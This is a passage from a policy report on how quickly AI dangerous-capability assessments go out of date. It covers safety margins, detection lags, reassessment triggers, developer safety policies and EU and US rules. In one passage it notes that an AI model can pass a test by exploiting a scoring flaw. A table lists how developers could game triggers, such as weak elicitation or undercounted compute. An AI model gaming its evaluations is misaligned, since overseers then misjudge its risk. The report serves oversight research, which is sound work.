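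GLM-5.3 is good enough at the second task to matter. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Attackers can also run such models cheaply. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

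These delays don't establish how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warns against that inference, and against applying its cyber results to other dangers such as biological weapons. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found the open-weight model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks. That was only three months after the jumps, so the result is consistent with a delay of 4 to 7 months but is weak evidence for one.

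The delay starts when the first closed model reaches a given level, which may be before the assessed model comes out. If the delay is four months and a company releases a model that only equals a competitor's three-month-old product, an open-weight model is likely to match it one month later.

### Taking the earliest date

Suppose that a company tests and releases a model on 1 March with a margin of 6 and a shortfall of 2, and that no earlier model was as capable.

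| What the company relies on | Growth or delay | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free models are weaker than this one | 4-month delay | 4.0 | 1 July |
| The test also covers the next models | 15x a year | 4.9 | late July |
| The released weights stay below the threshold | 5x a year, assumed | 8.2 | early November |

If the risk assessment relies on all three claims, it expires on 1 July, when the first of them is likely to fail. A company that tests every successor separately can ignore the second row. For an assessment of cyber risk alone, Barry's estimate would move the first date to September at the earliest, and the next models would then determine when the assessment expires.

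The period starts on the day of the test, so a company that publishes its results in May has already used half of the four months. It also has to finish the new tests before the old results expire. If the new tests take six weeks, it should begin them around 20 May.

### If progress doubles in speed

All of these periods get shorter if AI systems speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a definition that makes the effect easy to calculate. It treats the automation of AI research as a capability threshold, and one way Anthropic's models can cross it is if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

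Doubled progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and doubled progress means 81-fold growth a year. A fourfold margin lasts 7.6 months at the baseline rate and 3.8 months at the doubled rate. Doubling the annual growth factor from 9 to 18 instead would give 5.8 months, which is two months too long. If the baseline is 15-fold growth a year, doubled progress means 225-fold growth, and the same margin lasts 3.1 months.

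Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Under its definition, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

Confirming such a speed-up from finished models may take too long. A developer that releases a model every three months would need six months to see two fast steps in a row, but the margin would last less than four months. Anthropic's wording allows for this delay, because the company can consider the condition met if it observes or expects the doubled rate. An evaluator should likewise shorten the period on early evidence and lengthen it again if the speed-up doesn't appear.

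### When capability jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but some test results have jumped suddenly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

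In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points and GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, a small increase that the frontier usually makes in less than four months. An evaluator who applied that rate to Sol's failures would have had no reason to expect Astra to succeed completely.

The range was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services directly, and that no security team was watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. These caveats matter a good deal when judging the danger to real companies, but less when judging the size of the jump, since Sol failed on the same range.

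A model can also be ahead of a trend measured in its own field. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), a secondhand summary of an Epoch analysis, Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. If the 7-month estimate is right, a jump of that size would immediately use up a fourfold margin, which lasts only 6.1 months when growth is 15 times a year.

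Evaluators can allow for jumps by adding them to the period they want to cover. If an assessment has to stay valid for 6 months despite a jump equal to 7 months of growth, its margin has to cover 13 months of growth. At 15 times a year, that is a factor of about 19. Few test results could support a margin that large, so a developer working near a dangerous threshold may have to test each new model before using it.

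Engadget also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. At the start of December 2026, that meant any analysis more than 11 months old. The cut-off is lenient, because it allows an analysis from February 2026, which predates the jumps in April and the two Astra models.

### Where the danger begins

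The margin also depends on where the evaluators place the threshold. Larch's evaluators put it at 20 successful intrusions out of 40, which could be too high. If the ability to carry out real attacks without expert help begins at 14 successes, the margin before subtracting any shortfall falls from 7.8 to 3.1, and the period for successors falls from 9.1 months to 5 months.

Even a perfect score can leave the threshold uncertain. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The simulated network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that complicates most company networks. Some of those differences would make an attack harder and others easier.

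The threshold can move as well. It rises when companies install security updates or hire people to watch their networks, because a model then needs more ability to do the same damage. It falls when a criminal group learns to work with AI agents. An evaluator can calculate one date for the most likely threshold and another for the lowest plausible one, and should use the second if the harm would be catastrophic.

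### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Effective compute may track general ability reasonably well but still miss a dangerous skill. For example, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. eWeek reports that the model's new cyber abilities emerged at that stage. An evaluator who tracked only pre-training compute would have recorded no growth between the two models.

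Effective compute can include gains from post-training, but those gains differ by skill. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. If each scale rose 14 points a year, the six-point gap would equal about five months of growth, and one figure for effective compute can't be right for both skills.

Where a field has its own measure, the evaluator can leave compute out. Cyber evaluators can use the time horizon, and the formula keeps the same shape:

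months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ measured horizon)

Lyptus Research found that the horizon on offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of 2 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours. If an evaluator's conclusion would change at a horizon of 12 hours, new models would reach that level in about 11 months at this rate. With 10 million tokens, the same model had a horizon of 10.5 hours, which would shorten that time to 1.1 months.

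The shortfall in that case equaled 10 months of progress. Correcting it matters more than choosing between a doubling time of 5.7 months and AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months.

### How far tests lag behind capability

Evaluators can't account for a shortfall they haven't found. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem formally in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, placing every capability on a single scale of danger. A system's true level at time t is yₜ, and the evaluators' estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above yₜ never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

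The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity function r(y), the rate at which the tests detect ability around each level y. Imagine dividing the scale into thin slices. For the estimate to end up no higher than ŷ, the tests have to miss the ability in every slice between ŷ and yₜ. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives:

P(estimate is ŷ or lower) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

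If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of underestimating by at least a distance d is exp(−kd), and the average underestimate is 1/k, provided the true level is far above the bottom of the scale. Suppose the scale counts doublings of effective compute and k is 1. The tests fall short by one doubling on average, a factor of 2, as in the worked example. In one evaluation out of ten, they fall short by at least 2.3 doublings, a factor of 4.9. A shortfall of 4.9 would reduce a margin of 6 to 1.2, and fixed weights that gain fivefold a year would use that up in 1.5 months, compared with 8 months for the average shortfall.

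The same equation shows how late a warning may come. Once a developer's models have passed the threshold by d doublings, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is 1 − exp(−d). At a growth rate of 15 times a year, a doubling takes 3.1 months. The evaluators therefore have a 50% chance of detecting the crossing within about 2 months and a 90% chance within about 7, by which time several more models may be in use.

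Gaps between tests make this worse. If r is zero over a stretch of two doublings, no result can change while capability crosses that stretch, which takes six months at growth of 15 times a year. AISI's network ranges may have had such a gap between Zero Energy and the ranges GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing new investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators can follow ordinary progress and limit the delay in discovering a large jump.

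They also identify competition between developers as a cause of long lags, because it can prevent a good set of tests from being built up or stop the people in charge from acting on the results.

The model has weaknesses as a practical tool. Bova and colleagues accept that r is hard to estimate in such a young field, and the value of 1 used here is only an example. Dangerous abilities don't fall on a single scale, as GLM-5.3's uneven cyber results show. The assumption that estimates are never too high fails when an AI model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Still, the model gives evaluators a reason to treat a measured shortfall as an average and leave room for a much worse one.

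### Confidence that falls with age

*The AI Evaluability Gap* offers a more gradual alternative to a single expiry date, which implies that an assessment is sound one day and worthless the next. Srivastava and Sah score the evidence behind each decision, writing Conf(D | E) for the confidence, from 0 to 1, that decision D is justified given evidence E. An organisation should act only if this confidence exceeds a threshold τ(D), which it sets in advance and sets higher when a mistake would do more harm.

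The score applies to the evidence, not the system. In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, logs every case in which a doctor overrules it and monitors it for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure, so it can't justify the same confidence. Six properties of the evidence affect the score, including whether the evidence is still current and whether an independent party can verify it.

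Srivastava and Sah call the score a conceptual construct and give no formula for how fast it decays. They do allow organisations to express confidence as a probability, and the model by Bova and colleagues can supply one. Take a released model with a margin of 6, which is 2.58 doublings. Fixed weights that gain fivefold a year lose 0.19 doublings of margin each month. If the unknown shortfall still averages one doubling, the chance that the model remains below the threshold is 1 − exp(−remaining doublings):

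| Months since the test | Chance that the conclusion still holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 9 | 57% |
| 12 | 23% |

At 8 months, the date from the simple formula, the chance that the assessment is still valid is about 65%. That might be enough for a company deciding whether to keep using the model to sort customer emails. A company deciding whether to remove a filter against cyberattacks should want more. If it requires 90%, it has to repeat the test after six weeks, and if it requires 75%, after six months.

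The table assumes smooth gains, so a new harness or a stolen copy of the weights would lower the figures immediately. A new test that measured the shortfall could raise them. The company would need to start with a margin of about 25 to keep 90% confidence for a full year without a new test.

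## Choosing what triggers a new assessment

An assessment's calculated validity period relies on an estimated growth rate, and an important change may come before the period ends. Evaluators therefore also set trigger points for a new assessment, which can depend on time, training compute, a measured capability or an event such as a security incident.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
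|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Slow changes, and changes nobody noticed | Jumps between two dates | Release a stronger model just after a test |
| Compute | A larger training run, even before it starts | Better harnesses, bigger token budgets, cheap post-training | Leave some of the compute out of the count |
| Measured capability | Gains from any source | Skills the tests don't cover | Test with weak elicitation |
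| Event | New tools, wider access, incidents, stronger rivals | Changes nobody notices or reports | Define the event narrowly |

### Dates

A fixed date requires no judgement to apply, and outsiders can see whether a company has met it. A company that follows a schedule also tests when there has been no sign of trouble. If it tests every six months, an unnoticed change lasts three months on average, and six at most, before the next test can find it.

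Short intervals between assessments can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of evaluations finished three days late while its teams improved their elicitation, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The company then lengthened the interval to six months.

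Whether the longer interval was worthwhile depends on how the teams used the extra time. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, three more months reduce the safety margin by a factor of 2. Larch's evaluators found a 2.6-fold shortfall just by raising the token budget. A longer interval is worthwhile if evaluators use it to find shortfalls of that size, but not if they run the same weak tests half as often.

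### Compute

Compute is the only trigger that a developer can use before a model exists, because it knows how large a training run it is planning. Whether a new model requires a test depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a policy requires a test whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of its predecessor. A developer could release three successive models, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, and reach a 27-fold increase without a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment.

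A trigger based on raw training compute can also miss faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation that drew on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A compute trigger would therefore have required tests about as often as before, even though the models made nearly twice as much progress between them.

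Effective compute would capture the speed-up, but developers have to estimate it from test results. In version 2.2, Anthropic applied its fourfold rule to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, so the rule was already partly a capability trigger.

A developer also has some freedom in what it counts as training compute. In the earlier example of a small model trained on text from a larger one, including the larger model's training raised the total from 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That ninefold difference is bigger than any multiple the leading developers have used as a trigger.

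### Measured capability

A capability trigger responds to a gain in capability whatever its cause, but a company has to run some tests to find out whether a model has met the trigger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed this with two levels of testing. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If it wasn't, no further testing was necessary.

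The preliminary tests have to be hard enough to detect further gains. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second risk report. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

A capability trigger is also hard to apply if the threshold lies within the measurement error. Models can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR's estimate of 1.9 can't settle whether progress has doubled, because its interval includes 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already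 crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In a document dated the previous day, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

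A trigger based on expectations can fire earlier, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had recognised a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic's redactions, for example, kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers speed up too.

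The company that measures a capability may also control the threshold for it. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date that METR's assessment of the models applied to. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that a steady trend may just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. The reason is defensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic clarified the threshold or adjusted it for its own convenience.

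### Events

Some events matter because they undermine an assumption behind the assessment. A developer may give a model access to customers' email or open it to anonymous users, and neither step changes the model's score on the old tests. A rival's release can change the marginal risk, and an incident may show that a safeguard doesn't work as described in the assessment.

An event can trigger a new assessment only once somebody notices it. The August report disclosed that a classifier that filters Anthropic's models had had a gap for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk that its models help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons. The gap should have triggered a review when it opened, but no review could start until somebody found it.

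Public incident data isn't yet a reliable trigger for new assessments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports several weaknesses in this data, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped an attacker, even when other sources confirm that it did. Participants also worried that developers highlight good results and leave out failures. A company that keeps few logs will see few incidents, so a trigger based on reported incidents may reward poor monitoring.

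Participants suggested legally protecting companies that disclose risks in good faith and having a neutral body collect reports. They based this on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator.

### Changes in evidence, with a date as a backstop

The workshop dealt with risk models, which are structured estimates of how a harm could come about and how likely it is, with some of the numbers taken from AI evaluations. The experts didn't agree on how often to update such a model, but they generally preferred to update when the evidence changes substantively rather than follow a calendar alone. Their examples of such changes were a significantly more capable AI model, a newly documented attack campaign, new evaluation results and the failure of a core assumption. Evaluators who follow only a calendar may update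 too rarely when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't.

To make this work, Jackson and colleagues propose recording every assumption in the risk model, with the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. One entry might be how much expertise an attacker needs at a certain step, and another how well a defence works. When new information arrives, the people who maintain the risk model can see which entries it affects. They might learn about attackers from threat intelligence reports, incident databases and logs of how customers use an AI model. Outsiders usually can't see those logs, so for many assumptions only the developer could notice a change.

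The advice also applies to evaluations. In March, Larch's evaluators assumed that no freely downloadable model did better than Larch. If they had written that assumption down, they would have known in August which part of their assessment had failed.

A fixed date is still useful as a backstop because monitoring is imperfect. Suppose three important changes happen in six months and the company has an independent 80% chance of noticing each one. It then has a 49% chance of missing at least one. A fixed date limits how long a change can go undetected, provided the new test covers the part of the service that changed.

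Too many triggers can also do harm, because a team that has to run a full assessment after every event will start to rush. Workshop participants feared that risk modelling and AI evaluation lack the resources to keep up. A trigger can instead require a small test within days, and a full assessment only if that test shows a meaningful change.

### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

In October 2024 Anthropic kept its first trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which would take about six months at 15-fold growth a year. It lengthened the second trigger from three months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods to six. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much these methods add. Both triggers applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model with fixed weights could require a new assessment only because people had learned to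 use it better.

The same update dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer between a model's tested ability and the dangerous level. Anthropic's evaluations in one area of risk had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company concluded that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer, and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results.

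Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this system with Risk Reports covering all of the company's deployed models together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Two things require a separate analysis sooner:

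- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy does not quantify "significantly". Both conditions concern a new or newly assessed model, so they do not cover a better harness, a wider group of users or a failed safeguard for a model that Anthropic has already analysed. Anthropic can wait until the next Risk Report to address those changes, although the policy requires it to track changes in its safeguards and report noteworthy ones.

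A report describes models as of its coverage date, so its information is older than the publication date suggests. The August report came out on the 14th and, according to METR's review, covers models as of 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. If the next report comes six months after the last, in mid-February 2027, the information in the August report will be seven months old by then. In the meantime, Anthropic completed training runs for two more internal models, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4. Whether they need an earlier analysis depends on Anthropic's own judgement of their risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

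Outside review partly offsets this reliance on the company's judgement. Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. The November determination left unclear how this requirement applies in practice, because Anthropic judged that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not.

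*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is more critical. It describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on. The old numbers were crude, but they made lapses visible. For example, Anthropic could report that its tests were three days late only because its policy contained a deadline.

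Anthropic has since added a delay that a new model triggers automatically. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that from November 2026 the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. A six-week test programme would fit within the recommended delay but not within the 14 days Anthropic adopted.

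### The multiples that OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The second version, published in April 2025, replaced the compute trigger with event triggers. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It also covers existing models if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use them, for example by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. These triggers can require a new assessment even when compute has not doubled.

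In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, the company dropped both numbers and said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and more often if progress made the safety buffer inadequate. As the December 2025 study that graded developers' frameworks noted, such wording leaves both the buffer and the frequency undefined, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a test is overdue.

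### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines all four kinds of trigger. Developers can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules apply to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

Signatories to the Code run quick evaluations, often automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what a system can access and do, for example through its tools and permissions). Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework.

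A fuller process surrounds the Model Report, which explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop holding, so the report must contain its own list of triggers. Under Measure 7.6, the developer updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

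- further post-training, new tools or more inference compute that materially change what the model can do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the original evaluations were materially inaccurate, or much better methods of evaluation.

If a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish within a reasonable time. In any case, developers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

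A developer can skip the six-monthly backstop update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. But when a model's weights are fixed, the developer may not know that outsiders have found a better harness unless it tests again. An evaluator who wants the backstop to detect unnoticed changes should therefore require a small test before accepting that nothing has changed.

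Jackson and colleagues identify another gap in the Code, which requires state-of-the-art methods for modelling systemic risk but doesn't define them. Experts don't agree on what those methods are either, so two developers could meet the same deadline with assessments of very different quality.

### Review intervals in law

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mostly set intervals for reviewing a developer's safety framework, the document that describes how the developer manages risk. This review might not involve testing any model.

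| Rule | What the developer reviews or reports | Longest regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report for its most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions |
| EU Code of Practice | Adequacy of its framework and whether it follows it | 12 months, or sooner if it has reason for doubt |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | 1 year |
| California SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule |
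| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | 1 year |

California also has event triggers. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers decide how much modification is substantial, but their frameworks must explain how they decide and what would make them update the framework. Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its published criteria.

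A yearly interval is reasonable for reviewing procedures, such as who may approve a release. It would be far too long for a capability finding, because if training compute grows 15-fold a year, the finding stays valid for a year only if it allows for a 15-fold increase in compute.

### How fixed compute thresholds age

Laws also use compute to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning.

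A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the threshold. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 50 times the threshold. All five models compared earlier, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but only Grok 4 exceeds 10²⁶.

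Crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer very expensive. It costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. If rental prices followed the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, the cost would fall to about $6 million in two years.

A fixed compute threshold can also miss models it was meant to cover. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4 × 10²³ after three years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its estimated compute falls just below the EU's threshold. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the model's legal status could depend on records that only its developer has. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below California's threshold, though this estimate is even less certain.

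The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Regulators could also set the threshold relative to the largest existing run, for example at a tenth of its compute. That would keep the number of covered models steadier. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an undisclosed run had kept up with the long-term trend, the threshold should be about eight times higher. Regulators would therefore need compute figures that developers don't publish, although EU law already requires developers to notify the Commission of models that cross the law's own threshold.

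Even a well-chosen threshold is a poor trigger for retesting a model. It determines which models are covered, but once all of a developer's models exceed it, it can't show which have changed enough to need a new assessment. A retest trigger has to compare a model with the last version that evaluators tested.

### Modified models in the EU

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $18 million on the assumptions above. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would cost about half a million dollars and could still make a model much better at a narrow skill such as breaking into networks. So although compute is a convenient measure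 of which company did most of the development, it is a weak guide to whether the old assessment still holds.

The guidelines treat a developer's own changes differently: a model remains the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main pre-training run starts. A successor such as GLM-5.3, which its developer says uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, would count as the same model even though post-training gave it new cyber abilities. That change would not trigger any threshold for a new model, but it would trigger the duty to update the Model Report if the developer has signed the Code and recognises the change as material.

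### Triggers for Larch

In March, Larch's evaluators could have written five triggers into their assessment. Suppose they did, and also arranged to run the 40 tasks automatically each month using the best public harness. Suppose also that the June training added only 2% to Larch's compute.

| Trigger set on 1 March | When it would have fired |
|---|---|
| 1 August, as the latest date for a full test | 1 August |
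| Twice the training compute of the March weights | Not before Larch 2 |
| 12 successes in the monthly run | June |
| A new checkpoint under the same name | June |
| An open-weight model that completes 20 tasks | August |

The new checkpoint would have fired two triggers, so the evaluators would have found out about it even if the company hadn't told them. It completed 16 tasks in June, enough to fire the monthly trigger but four short of the 20 that would change the assessment's conclusion. If the evaluators had then reset the monthly trigger to 17 successes, the July harness would have fired it again, and a full test would have found the 24 successes in July instead of September.

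## Checking the calculation against assessments made in 2025 and 2026

Larch's history was invented, and its triggers fell on convenient dates. Real assessments are a harder test of the calculated periods, and of the six months that both the EU Code of Practice and Anthropic's policy allow between regular reports. Several findings from 2025 and 2026 are dated clearly enough to show how long they stayed valid and whether retesting after six months would have been soon enough.

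### AISI's estimates of cyber progress

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its cyber tasks doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. By mid-May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends. Each estimate was out of date after about three months. An evaluator who checked the growth rate every six months would have used the November figure until May, even though AISI revised it in February and Mythos Preview was announced in April.

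An error in the growth rate leads directly to an error in the validity period. Under the time-horizon formula, a fourfold margin lasts 16 months at the November rate and 9.4 months at the February rate.

Models improved faster than either rate would have predicted. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. If an evaluator's conclusion would have changed at eight hours, which is 30 times as long, the formula gives 39 months to reach that point at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. By mid-May, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt with the same token budget.

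The comparison is uncertain because another model may already have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September, and because six tasks are few for estimating a time horizon, especially as AISI timed few people on them. But these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 23 months and 8 months. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

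AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but it covered only models already in the sample, so it can't show how much the next model would change the estimate.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* rated that model below High for cybersecurity and predicted that models would cross the threshold in the near future. On 18 December 2025, the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating and repeated the prediction. Forty-nine days later, on 5 February 2026, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) announced OpenAI's first launch at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached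 the threshold, but it couldn't rule that out.

The December rating of GPT-5.2-Codex may still be correct, because the February rating concerns a different model. But a developer that relied on the December result for six months would not have tested again until 18 June, more than four months after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI avoided this delay by assessing each new frontier model.

The step to Critical came in two stages. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that a few days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, had left the company unable to rule out the higher level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the statement to 7 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

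- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Almost seven months separate the first High launch from the first Critical model, but OpenAI used different standards of evidence for the two ratings. It gave the High rating as a precaution, and the Critical rating after experts had watched Astra turn unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks. The time from one "cannot rule out" judgment to the next, 183 days, is a fairer comparison.

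At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute rises 3.9-fold in 183 days and 1.4-fold in 49 days. If progress was smooth, OpenAI's models were about 1.4-fold below High in December and about 3.9-fold below Critical in February. Nobody measured either margin independently, so these figures don't confirm the formula. They suggest that a rating accompanied by a prediction of imminent change should have a validity period of weeks.

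A test six months after the February launch would have fallen on 5 August, two days before OpenAI's statement about Astra. That timing was lucky, because if OpenAI had finished an equally capable model in June, the test would have come about two months late.

### A forecast and a correction

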